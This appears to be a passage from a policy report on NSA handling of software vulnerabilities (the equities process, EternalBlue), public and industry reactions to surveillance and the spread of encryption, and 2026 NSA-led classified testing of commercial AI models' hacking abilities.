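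The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith thought this fell short of what the review group wanted. Goldsmith (2014) pointed out in *Thoughts on White House Statement on Cyber Vulnerabilities* that Daniel had said only that disclosure was right "in the majority of cases", whereas the reviewers would have allowed secrecy only in "rare instances". An agency that reported 51 flaws out of 100 could satisfy Daniel's wording without coming close to the reviewers' standard. Daniel also had not promised that departments outside the intelligence world would always take part.

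Intelligence officials told Sanger that giving up zero-days would be "unilateral disarmament", because China would keep using them. The NSA had used four in its attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. A White House official who favoured broad reforms could not imagine any president completely giving up a technology that might one day prevent a war. This is a serious argument for keeping some flaws, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading, because patching a flaw also stops China from using it, whereas scrapping an American missile leaves China's missiles intact.

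A patch helps more if an enemy has found the same flaw or soon will. Researchers who traced the histories of more than 200 zero-days found that a quarter lasted less than 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature they examined predicted which flaws would last, so an official who decides to keep a flaw is guessing how long it will stay secret.

### How the government decides

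In November 2017 the Trump administration published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the procedure by which the government decides whether to disclose a flaw. "Equities" is Washington's word for the interests at stake. A written procedure had existed since 2010, but the public had seen only a version with passages blacked out. Dark Reading (2017) described the new charter as a response to demands for openness after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's hacking tools. It set out these steps:

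1. An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known reports it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosure or secrecy.
2. The secretariat informs the other members within one working day. Those with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they have seven working days to settle the matter. After that it goes to the Equities Review Board, which decides by majority vote if it cannot reach agreement.
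4. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the manufacturer, within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Ten departments and agencies sit on the board, including the CIA and the Department of Defense (which represents the NSA and Cyber Command), as well as Commerce, State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. This membership answered Goldsmith's doubt about who would take part, though nobody from outside the government has a seat. The board considers the danger to users, the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, and the likely effect on American companies and foreign relations. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

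Some flaws never reach the board. Officials can report a flaw quickly without a review if researchers found it in order to have it fixed, and badly configured equipment does not count as a flaw. A more worrying exemption covers agreements with foreign governments or private sellers that restrict what the United States may disclose. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked an office party in San Bernardino, California. It did not buy the technical details, so it said it had nothing to submit for review. Agencies can avoid the process by buying the use of a flaw without learning how it works.

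Any president can also change the rules. A critic named Wilson welcomed the charter in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) but warned that it was "policy not law" and could change "with the stroke of a pen". Senators from both parties had introduced a bill in May 2017 to write the process into law, but Congress did not pass it.

Britain published its own procedure for handling software flaws in 2018. The NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees it, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how GCHQ applies it. The American process has no comparable judicial check. Britain's arrangement gives the defensive side a stronger position, although reporting the flaws is still up to GCHQ.

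### Counting the flaws

The NSA told Reuters in November 2015 that it informed American companies of more than 90 per cent of the serious flaws it found. As Volz noted, the agency did not say how soon, so it could have used some of them first. The percentage also doesn't show how dangerous the withheld flaws were. An agency that found a hundred flaws could report the ninety least dangerous, keep the other ten and still have a rate of 90 per cent.

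Congress later required yearly public figures. Senator Ron Wyden's office released the first to become public in early 2025, and they showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. It had considered ten of these in earlier years and evidently kept them secret, so the later reviews sometimes reverse a decision. But the figures did not include the number of flaws it was still keeping secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 39 were nearly all the flaws it knew about or only a small part.

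### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It could take over a vulnerable machine remotely, without a password or a click from the user. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. They said the agency had gathered a great deal of intelligence with it, but some staff had thought the flaw so dangerous that they discussed telling Microsoft.

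The Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of them, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It spread using EternalBlue, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in another attack, NotPetya, which the White House estimated caused $10 billion in damage.

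In the NSA's defence, it warned Microsoft before the leak, and most of WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch released two months earlier. Some would no doubt have ignored an earlier patch too, but with several more years, many would have installed it or replaced their computers. The agency also seems to have reported the flaw only because it had lost control of the tool, so the warning is poor evidence that it would have reported the flaw otherwise.

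EternalBlue is also a test of Obama's policy, because the NSA kept the flaw for about three years after he had decided that it should normally disclose major ones. Windows ran on computers in hospitals, banks and the Pentagon, so there was a case for disclosure under several of Daniel's nine questions. The public does not know whether the board never considered the flaw, or considered it and thought the intelligence was worth the risk.

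Others could also obtain the NSA's methods without a leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of related NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have copied them from an attack it had observed, in which case the NSA exposed the tools by using them. Clarke and colleagues had urged officials to revive an old precept, the "Front-Page Rule", under which the government should act in secret only if, after a leak, it could persuade Americans that the action was necessary and wise. The NSA could have defended using EternalBlue to spy on foreign targets, but it would have found it much harder to persuade hospital patients that the flaw should stay open for more than five years.

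### The Windows flaw of January 2020

On 14 January 2020 Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in how Windows 10 checked digital certificates. It credited the NSA with reporting the flaw, the first time it had publicly credited the agency with reporting one. Certificates authenticate programs as well as websites. An authority that signs certificates using an elliptic curve has a secret number d and publishes the point Q = dG, where G is the curve's standard starting point. Only someone who knows d should be able to sign a certificate in the authority's name.

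Windows checked that a certificate carried the authority's Q, but did not properly check that it used the standard G. A forger could therefore supply a different starting point, G′, equal to Q. Since Q = 1 × G′, the secret number matching the authority's public point was then 1, and the forger could sign as the authority without solving the discrete logarithm problem. As with Dual EC, the mathematics of the curve was sound, but the software accepted a point that it should have checked first.

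A spy could have used the flaw to disguise malicious software as a trusted company's program or to impersonate a secure website. The NSA gave up that opportunity by reporting the flaw, and Neuberger told reporters that being open about such reports was part of building trust. Researchers published working demonstrations within days of the patch, so the flaw was easy to exploit once it was known. American officials also relied on Windows 10, so the agency had a strong defensive reason to report it.

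The disclosure is good evidence that the NSA will sometimes give up a useful flaw. It is weaker evidence of the agency's usual practice, because the NSA can publicize the flaws it reports and say nothing about the rest, or about how long it waited. Eight months earlier, Britain's NCSC had reported BlueKeep, a flaw more comparable to EternalBlue, to Microsoft. BlueKeep was in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and an attacker could have used it to spread a program from machine to machine, as WannaCry had spread. GCHQ could have found the flaw very valuable for spying, but the NCSC, its defensive branch, had it repaired.

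## How the public, companies and internet engineers reacted

The NSA lost less of the general public's trust than the uproar of 2013 suggested. American opinion turned against its surveillance slowly and by a moderate margin, and few people changed how they used the internet. Companies and engineers reacted more strongly, encrypting much of the traffic that spies had been able to read from cables. In December 2024, American officials themselves advised people to use encrypted messages.

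### American opinion

Pollsters asked about the telephone programme as early as May 2006, when a newspaper reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of millions of Americans. In a Washington Post/ABC News poll, 63 per cent called this acceptable, but in one by USA Today and Gallup only 43 per cent approved and 51 per cent disapproved. According to Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013), 33 per cent of Americans followed the newspaper's story very closely, compared with 27 per cent for the Verizon order seven years later. The polls below asked about other kinds of surveillance or came after the leak:

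| Date | What the pollsters asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Monitoring everyone's email and online activity to prevent terrorism | 45% | 47% |
| January 2006 | Listening to suspects' calls and reading their emails without court approval | 51% | 47% |
| 6–9 June 2013 | Secret court orders to track the calls of millions of Americans | 56% | 41% |
| 7–9 June 2013 | Monitoring everyone's email and online activity to prevent terrorism | 45% | 52% |
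| 12–16 June 2013 | Collecting telephone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts | 48% | 47% |
| July 2013 | The same | 50% | 44% |
| January 2014 | The same | 40% | 53% |

The answers depended heavily on the wording. In a single survey just after the leak, 56 per cent accepted court orders to track calls, but only 45 per cent would let the government monitor "everyone's email". The drop from 56 to 48 per cent a week later was therefore probably due more to the new question than to a change of mind. The last three rows are better evidence because the question stayed the same. Pew Research Center (2013) first asked it in mid-June, and Pew Research Center's *Obama’s NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014) reported the later answers. Approval held steady over the summer but had fallen ten points by January, after newspapers had also reported on Bullrun and Merkel's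 telephone. Obama's speech on surveillance that month made no difference, and half the public had heard nothing about his proposals.

Americans were split almost evenly over whether the leaks had served the public interest (45 per cent) or harmed it (43 per cent), but 56 per cent wanted the government to prosecute Snowden. People under 30 viewed him much more favourably, though only 12 per cent of them had followed the first stories very closely.

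Views of surveillance also depended on who was president. In January 2006, under George W. Bush, 75 per cent of Republicans and 37 per cent of Democrats accepted the NSA's surveillance. In June 2013, under Obama, the figures were 52 and 64 per cent. The two questions described different programmes, and the 2006 programme involved no court, but that can't easily explain why the parties moved in opposite directions. Views of other agencies shifted in the same way after Trump returned to office. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans' opinions of the FBI and the Justice Department had improved sharply while Democrats' had worsened, so the overall ratings changed only modestly. Some of what polls measure as trust in an agency is evidently trust in the president who controls it.

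The shift against surveillance did not last in the United States. In July 2013 Pew found that 47 per cent of Americans worried more that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, and 35 per cent that they had not gone far enough. By December 2015, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, the figures were 28 and 56 per cent. The NSA remained fairly popular. In January 2015, 51 per cent viewed it favourably and 37 per cent unfavourably.

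More recent polls show neither hostility to the NSA nor much confidence in it. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February survey of 1,063 adult citizens, found that 29 per cent chose one of the two most trusting answers about the agency, 29 per cent one of the two least trusting, and 29 per cent the middle one. The rest had no opinion. YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2025) had found the trusting ahead by 30 to 27 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. In 2026, more people distrusted the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security than distrusted the NSA. Polls like these cannot separate the effects of the events of 2013 from those of later events.

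### Opinion abroad

Foreigners, who were the main targets of American surveillance, objected to it more strongly than Americans did. Pew surveyed 44 countries in spring 2014 and found that majorities in nearly all of them opposed American monitoring of their country's citizens. The share of Germans who thought the US government respected its people's personal freedoms fell from 81 to 58 per cent in a year. Yet the share with a favourable view of the United States fell only from 53 to 51 per cent.

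*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, a study of American internet use, cites polls in which German internet users' mistrust of how governments and companies handled data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013. But only a minority said they had changed how they managed their own data.

### Wikipedia and the fear of being watched

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid something legal because they fear the consequences. This is hard to prove, since nobody records the pages that people decide not to open. The November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organization, found that 28 per cent of respondents had censored themselves, but writers worried about surveillance were probably more willing than others to respond.

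Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked at behaviour instead. He took a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and found 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched its terrorism section, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". People opened these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. He added up the views for each month and fitted this equation:

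views = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (1 after the leak, 0 before) + β₃ × (months since the leak)

The first two terms describe the trend before June 2013. β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop at that point, and β₃ measures any change in the trend afterwards. Penney left out the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic in two of the months. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month. They dropped at once by about 694,000, or just under 25 per cent, and then declined by about 26,000 a month.

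But traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia also dipped by 15 per cent that June. Penney therefore compared the 30 terrorism articles that raised the most privacy concerns with articles on less worrying subjects:

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Drop after statistical correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | 26% | 25% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% | 7% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% | – |

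The correction accounts for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, which can make a chance pattern look more certain than it is. Without the correction, the security articles fell almost as much as the terrorism articles. Penney describes their 19 per cent drop as statistically insignificant in the text, but his appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, which researchers would normally count as significant. With the correction, the drop becomes small enough to be chance, and the contrast Penney expected appears.

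The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the study's care but noted that it counted only views from desktop computers, while readers were moving to their phones. That shift could account for part of the long decline, but it is less likely to explain a sudden drop in one group of articles and not another. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is a bigger problem, because it could have raised interest in terrorism just before the leak and made a return to normal reading levels look like an effect of fear. Comparison with articles about bridges is a poor check for this. The study is good evidence that people read less about terrorism after June 2013, and moderate evidence that surveillance was the reason.

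### Google searches in eleven countries

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) studied 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from the same government list, some were potentially embarrassing, and others were the most popular searches of 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with people such as the government or a friend. The researchers then compared weekly search figures before and after 6 June 2013.

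After the leak, searches for the terms that raters thought most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent, with a larger drop in the United States than elsewhere. People outside the United States also searched less for personally sensitive terms. To check whether this was just a summer lull, Marthews and Tucker repeated the test with the same date in 2012 and found no such drop. They still found a fall in 2013 when they compared only the five weeks before and after the leak.

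In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker said she had expected the disclosures to have no effect on searches, while her co-author, who ran a group that campaigned on surveillance, thought they might. She put the fall in American searches at about 5 per cent in that earlier version of the study, so the size of the fall depends on the analysis. Google publishes each term's share of all searches rather than the number of searches, so a term's share can fall because people searched more for other things. The government's own list included harmless words such as "agriculture", and raters gave its terms an average of only 1.62 out of 5 for the risk of getting into trouble with the government.

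The result was therefore a small change in many people's behaviour, or a larger change in a few people's. Press reports made the change sound dramatic. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the claim that Americans had "stopped searching on forbidden words" a wild exaggeration.

### The study that found little change

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reached a more sceptical conclusion, using records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and several other sources. The share of American users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the first PRISM stories. When Prince George was born that July, the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 percentage points in a day. Use of Tor, a network that hides whom its users communicate with, grew by up to 10 per cent, but the increase lasted only three weeks and involved no more than 15,000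 Americans. Visits to web pages about privacy soon fell below their earlier level, although the press kept writing about surveillance.

By spring 2014, Google searches about the NSA had fallen to 19 per cent of their 2013 peak, according to Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA*. That was still about twice the level before the leak. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, grew quickly but ended 2013 with only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic.

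These findings are compatible with the two studies of chilling effects, which measured different behavior. Avoiding an article on dirty bombs takes no effort, whereas installing Tor takes time and some skill. A person can also feel uneasy about being watched without wanting to read about privacy. In a later chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker argued that research had established a meaningful effect and that the debate should turn to how to respond. Their conclusion is reasonable for the months after June 2013, but none of these studies followed people long enough to show that the effect lasted.

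### The forecasts for cloud computing

American companies feared that foreigners would stop trusting them with their data. In summer 2013 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, asked its members about PRISM, and 56 per cent of those outside the United States said they were less likely to use an American cloud service. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, used the survey to forecast that American providers would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. For the lower figure he assumed that they would eventually lose 10 per cent of the foreign market to competitors, and for the higher one 20 per cent. An analyst at Forrester, a research company, thought the loss could reach $180 billion.

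Some American companies lost business. The German government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014, and Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's after learning that the NSA had spied on its president. But there was no general move away from American cloud providers. Amazon's cloud division grew from about $3.1 billion in revenue in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. Microsoft offered Germans a separate cloud whose data Deutsche Telekom guarded, but too few customers wanted it, and Microsoft stopped accepting new ones in 2018.

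Castro's think tank argued in 2015 that the losses would probably be far above its first estimate, but it gave no new total. American companies might have grown even faster without the leaks, though nobody can check. The market figures do contradict the forecast's main assumption, that foreign competitors would take a large share from the Americans. Customers who distrusted the NSA often had no European service that was as good or as cheap, just as governments had no substitute for NIST.

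### The links between data centres

On 30 October 2013 Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported in the *Washington Post* that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, under a programme called MUSCULAR. Gmail users' connections to Google were already encrypted, but Google decrypted the messages at the edge of its network and sent copies between its data centres unencrypted, because it regarded those cables as private. An NSA slide labelled this point "SSL added and removed here!" with a smiley face (SSL was the older name for TLS). In one 30-day period the NSA sent more than 181 million new records from this source to its headquarters.

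In 2012 Google had approved a plan to encrypt these links, and in June 2013 it had sped up the work. Within days of the MUSCULAR story, a Google engineer wrote that the traffic shown on the slides was now encrypted. Yahoo had encrypted its links by the end of March 2014. Microsoft's chief lawyer, Brad Smith, compared government snooping to an "advanced persistent threat", the industry's usual term for hackers backed by a foreign state.

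Even after the cables were encrypted, the NSA could still demand a foreign target's messages under Section 702. But some surveillance that only the intelligence agencies could see before now went through the company, which could object.

### Surveillance as a technical attack

Engineers in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) discussed the leaks at a meeting in Vancouver in November 2013. IETF members normally hum to show agreement instead of voting, and the hum for treating mass surveillance as an attack was overwhelming. In May 2014 the IETF published this position as RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*.

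The document defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often secret collection of the content or metadata of communications. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean anything that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. The motive is irrelevant because a protocol cannot distinguish between people who copy its traffic to hunt terrorists, sell advertisements or steal passwords. From then on, IETF protocol designers had to consider pervasive monitoring and reduce it where they could. The document does not guarantee that monitoring will be prevented, and companies remain free to ignore the resulting standards.

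RFC 7258 broke less with the past than its title suggests. The IETF had supported strong encryption in 1996, during the dispute over Clipper, and had refused in 2000 to build wiretapping into its standards. The RFC was new in treating the collection of everybody's traffic as a fault that engineers should design against. In securitization terms, an audience with the power to act had openly accepted Snowden's claim.

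### Encrypted websites

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in March 2015 and announced that June that it would use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's protocol, for all visitors. Anyone tapping an unencrypted connection can see which page a person is reading, such as Wikipedia's "dirty bomb" article. With HTTPS, an eavesdropper can usually see only which site the person is visiting.

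Firefox users loaded about 40 per cent of pages over HTTPS in late 2015, 58 per cent in June 2017 and 81 per cent in February 2020. One reason for the rise was Let's Encrypt, a charity that opened to the public in December 2015 and issued certificates free and automatically. Until then, a website's owner usually had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand. In 2014 Google also began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results, and from 2018 its browser labelled all other sites "not secure".

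### Throwing away the keys

In the older form of HTTPS, the browser chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's permanent public key. An agency could record the traffic, obtain the matching private key years later and read everything it had stored. The NSA's database of keys shows this was a realistic danger. In summer 2013, the FBI demanded the private key of Lavabit, the email service Snowden had used. The key would have exposed the traffic of about 400,000 other customers. Lavabit's owner closed the service in August.

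Forward secrecy prevents this by using a new temporary key for each connection. On an elliptic curve with the starting point G, the server picks a random number a and sends aG, and the browser picks b and sends bG. Each side multiplies the point it receives by its own number, so both get the same point, abG, from which they derive the key. An eavesdropper sees only aG and bG and would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find a or b. Both sides then delete their numbers. The permanent key only signs the server's message to prove who sent it, so someone who later steals it can impersonate the server but can't read old recordings.

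Forward secrecy depends on a and b being unpredictable, so it would not have helped against Dual EC. Whoever held the secret number could have calculated the temporary keys too.

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, removed the older key-exchange method. A group representing large American banks had asked in 2016 to keep it, because the banks recorded their own internal traffic and decrypted it to look for fraud and faults. The cryptographer Kenny Paterson refused, saying the working group was trying to build a more secure internet. The banks' need was genuine, but a protocol that lets a bank decrypt its stored traffic also lets anyone who steals the bank's key decrypt it.

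### How much Snowden caused

End-to-end encryption goes further than HTTPS, because only the sender and receiver hold the keys and the company carrying the message cannot read it. WhatsApp began to introduce it in 2014 and completed it in April 2016 for a billion users. Its co-founder Jan Koum explained the decision by his childhood in the Soviet Union, where people did not feel free to speak. Like most of the other changes, end-to-end encryption had begun before the leaks:

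| Change | Before June 2013 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS by default | Gmail (2010), Twitter (2012) | Yahoo Mail (2014), Wikipedia (2015) |
| Free certificates | Let's Encrypt's founders start work (2012) and register their charity (May 2013) | Service opens (2015) |
| Encrypted links between data centres | Google approves its plan (2012) | Google speeds up (2013), Yahoo finishes (2014) |
| Forward secrecy | Google (2011) | Twitter (2013), all connections using TLS 1.3 (2018) |
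| End-to-end encrypted messages | Apple's iMessage (2011) | WhatsApp (2014–2016) |

The early moves to encrypt web traffic had other causes. Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, and in 2010 a free program called Firesheep let anybody in a café take over other customers' Facebook accounts. Cheap certificates and browser warnings probably did more than any news about the NSA to get small websites to encrypt, since their owners had little reason to expect the agency's attention.

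James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said in April 2016 that Snowden had accelerated the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He based this on NSA forecasts from before the leaks, which outsiders have not been able to check, and he had an interest in showing that the leaks did harm. But the leaks did speed up the spread of encryption. They seem to have mattered most at companies that had lagged behind, such as Yahoo, and at the IETF, where they helped to settle an old argument. Most of the technology would have arrived anyway, though probably later and in fewer products.

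### The police objection

Police forces argue that this has made their investigations harder. In October 2014 James Comey, then the FBI's director, warned that investigators were "going dark", meaning that they increasingly could not read a suspect's messages or open a suspect's phone, even with a judge's warrant. His complaint differed from the NSA's because it concerned targeted searches, for which investigators must name a suspect and give a judge a reason. Critics of bulk collection had asked for exactly this kind of surveillance, but end-to-end encryption blocks it too.

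The harm from encryption is real, though hard to measure. The FBI repeatedly said it had been unable to open 7,775 phones in a single year, but admitted in May 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The evidence on child abuse is stronger. In December 2023 Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default, so it could no longer scan them for known images of child abuse. American companies' reports of suspected child exploitation then fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a new practice of combining related reports, but the number of separate incidents in 2024 was still only 29.2 million.

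Officials want companies to be able to decrypt users' data, but only under a court order. Fifteen computer scientists, including Landau, Rivest, Blaze and Schneier, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that nobody knew how to build this safely. To read old messages on request, a company would have to keep keys that forward secrecy requires it to delete. Foreign intelligence services would try to steal those keys, and other governments would demand the same access. Supporters have yet to produce a design that satisfies independent experts, though these arguments do not prove that every scheme must fail.

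The dispute continues. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup protection from British customers in response. American officials objected and announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand. Two months later, newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

### The advice of December 2024

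In autumn 2024 the American government discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into the networks of several large telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. The hackers stole many call records, listened to some politicians' and officials' calls, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to make their networks easy for the police to tap. The intrusion was therefore an example of the danger that the fifteen scientists had described, although the hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched equipment.

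On 3 December Jeff Greene of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles civilian cyber defence, told reporters that "encryption is your friend" and advised Americans to use it for texts and calls. The NSA joined CISA and the FBI in urging telephone companies to encrypt as much of their traffic as possible. Two weeks later CISA told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, such as the free app Signal.

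The FBI maintained its objection. On the same call with reporters, one of its officials recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for systems that let a company hand over readable messages when a court orders it. Signal cannot do that, so the government was advising people to use a kind of app that the FBI wanted to change.

The agencies' advice to encrypt messages did not hide telephone companies' records of ordinary calls, the kind the NSA had once collected in bulk. But people could follow the advice without trusting the agencies, because Signal publishes its code and cryptographers with no connection to the government had spent years looking for faults in its design.

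## The NSA's classified testing of AI models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, put the NSA in charge of judging how well commercial AI models can hack into computers. The agency's tests are classified, and the White House has also kept secret the rules under which companies submit their models. A civilian centre stopped publishing its own test results that summer. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, but it is also trying out some of the same models for its own operations.

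### How the NSA got the job

In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld the first version of its model Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Other companies soon had similar models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Officials wanted to know about such abilities before a model came out.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian body within NIST, already tested models under voluntary agreements with their makers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that its parent, the Commerce Department, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May. But the White House was also considering a testing centre inside the intelligence community. Commerce officials resisted, according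 to a *Washington Post* report cited in Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*. The order settled the dispute largely in the NSA's favour.

### The terms of the order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model meets the threshold and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. This limited release may come well before the public can use the model.

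The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The phrase is loose, but read strictly it covers only where the threshold lies. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), took it to mean that the director also decides which models cross the threshold. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, thought it let the director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The director very likely has at least the power to set the threshold and decide which models cross it, because the order names nobody else to do so.

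NIST advised on the design of the benchmark and framework, but the director does not have to consult it about the determination. NIST relied on the NSA's expertise when the government chose a cipher in the 1970s, and again with Dual EC, but it made the formal decision both times. For AI models, the NSA provides the expertise and also makes the decision.

The order does not make companies wait for approval of new models, and it states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for them. It also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

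### What a threshold means

A hacking benchmark is normally a set of tasks with a clear test of success. For instance, the tester might hide a file on a computer with a known weakness and ask the model to break in and fetch it. The model's score is the share of tasks it completes, and the threshold is a particular score.

The result depends heavily on how the tester runs the test. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a particular computer on each attempt. If the tester allows 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The same model could therefore fall well below the threshold with one attempt and well above it with 50. Better tools and more computing time can also raise the chance of success.

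Even if the NSA announced that a model had crossed its threshold, outsiders could not tell what this meant without knowing the conditions of the test. Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers, too, may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that they had no chance to comment on the criteria, although they usually do when a federal agency sets a standard.

### Voluntary testing and official requests

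Companies cannot refuse the label, even if they decline to hand over a model. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the NSA can assess any model it likes and need not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that being labelled "isn't voluntary at all". The order itself attaches few consequences to labelling, but the label matters more if other officials use it to justify pressuring a company.

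Officials were already pressuring companies that June. A government directive made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The NSA joined the technical talks over restoring Anthropic's models, but the Commerce Department led them, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The restrictions on both companies' models had ended by August.

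A report that December suggested that such interventions were more common than the public knew. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but broadly approved of it. The article was mainly about AI companies' progress towards breaking encryption. He gave no source for these statements, did not name the models, and did not make clear whether the NSA or another office had rejected them. Some may have been the models already known from June.

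If the report is right, the government has something close to the approval process that the order expressly does not authorize. A company that needs federal contracts or export permission cannot easily refuse an official request. Juniper apparently added Dual EC to its firewalls to satisfy a large customer, though no law required it. Under a formal licensing system, a company would at least receive a written refusal that it could challenge, whereas customers and courts may never learn of a private request.

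### CAISI stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. The report relied on several unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The halt in publication is better established. Members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped, and it was still not publishing its research in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

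Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that CAISI be free to publish as much as possible. He pointed to its reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including an evaluation released on 1 May. CAISI had used these reports to warn businesses of security weaknesses in the models. Budd also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted the two bodies to work together, with the NSA handling threats to national security and CAISI informing researchers and companies.

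CAISI was in a weak position to defend its public role. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the head of NIST was its acting director. Its budget was $10 million a year.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees would tone down or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money and attention. It might, but an informal reporting line makes it hard for outsiders to find out who changed a finding, or why.

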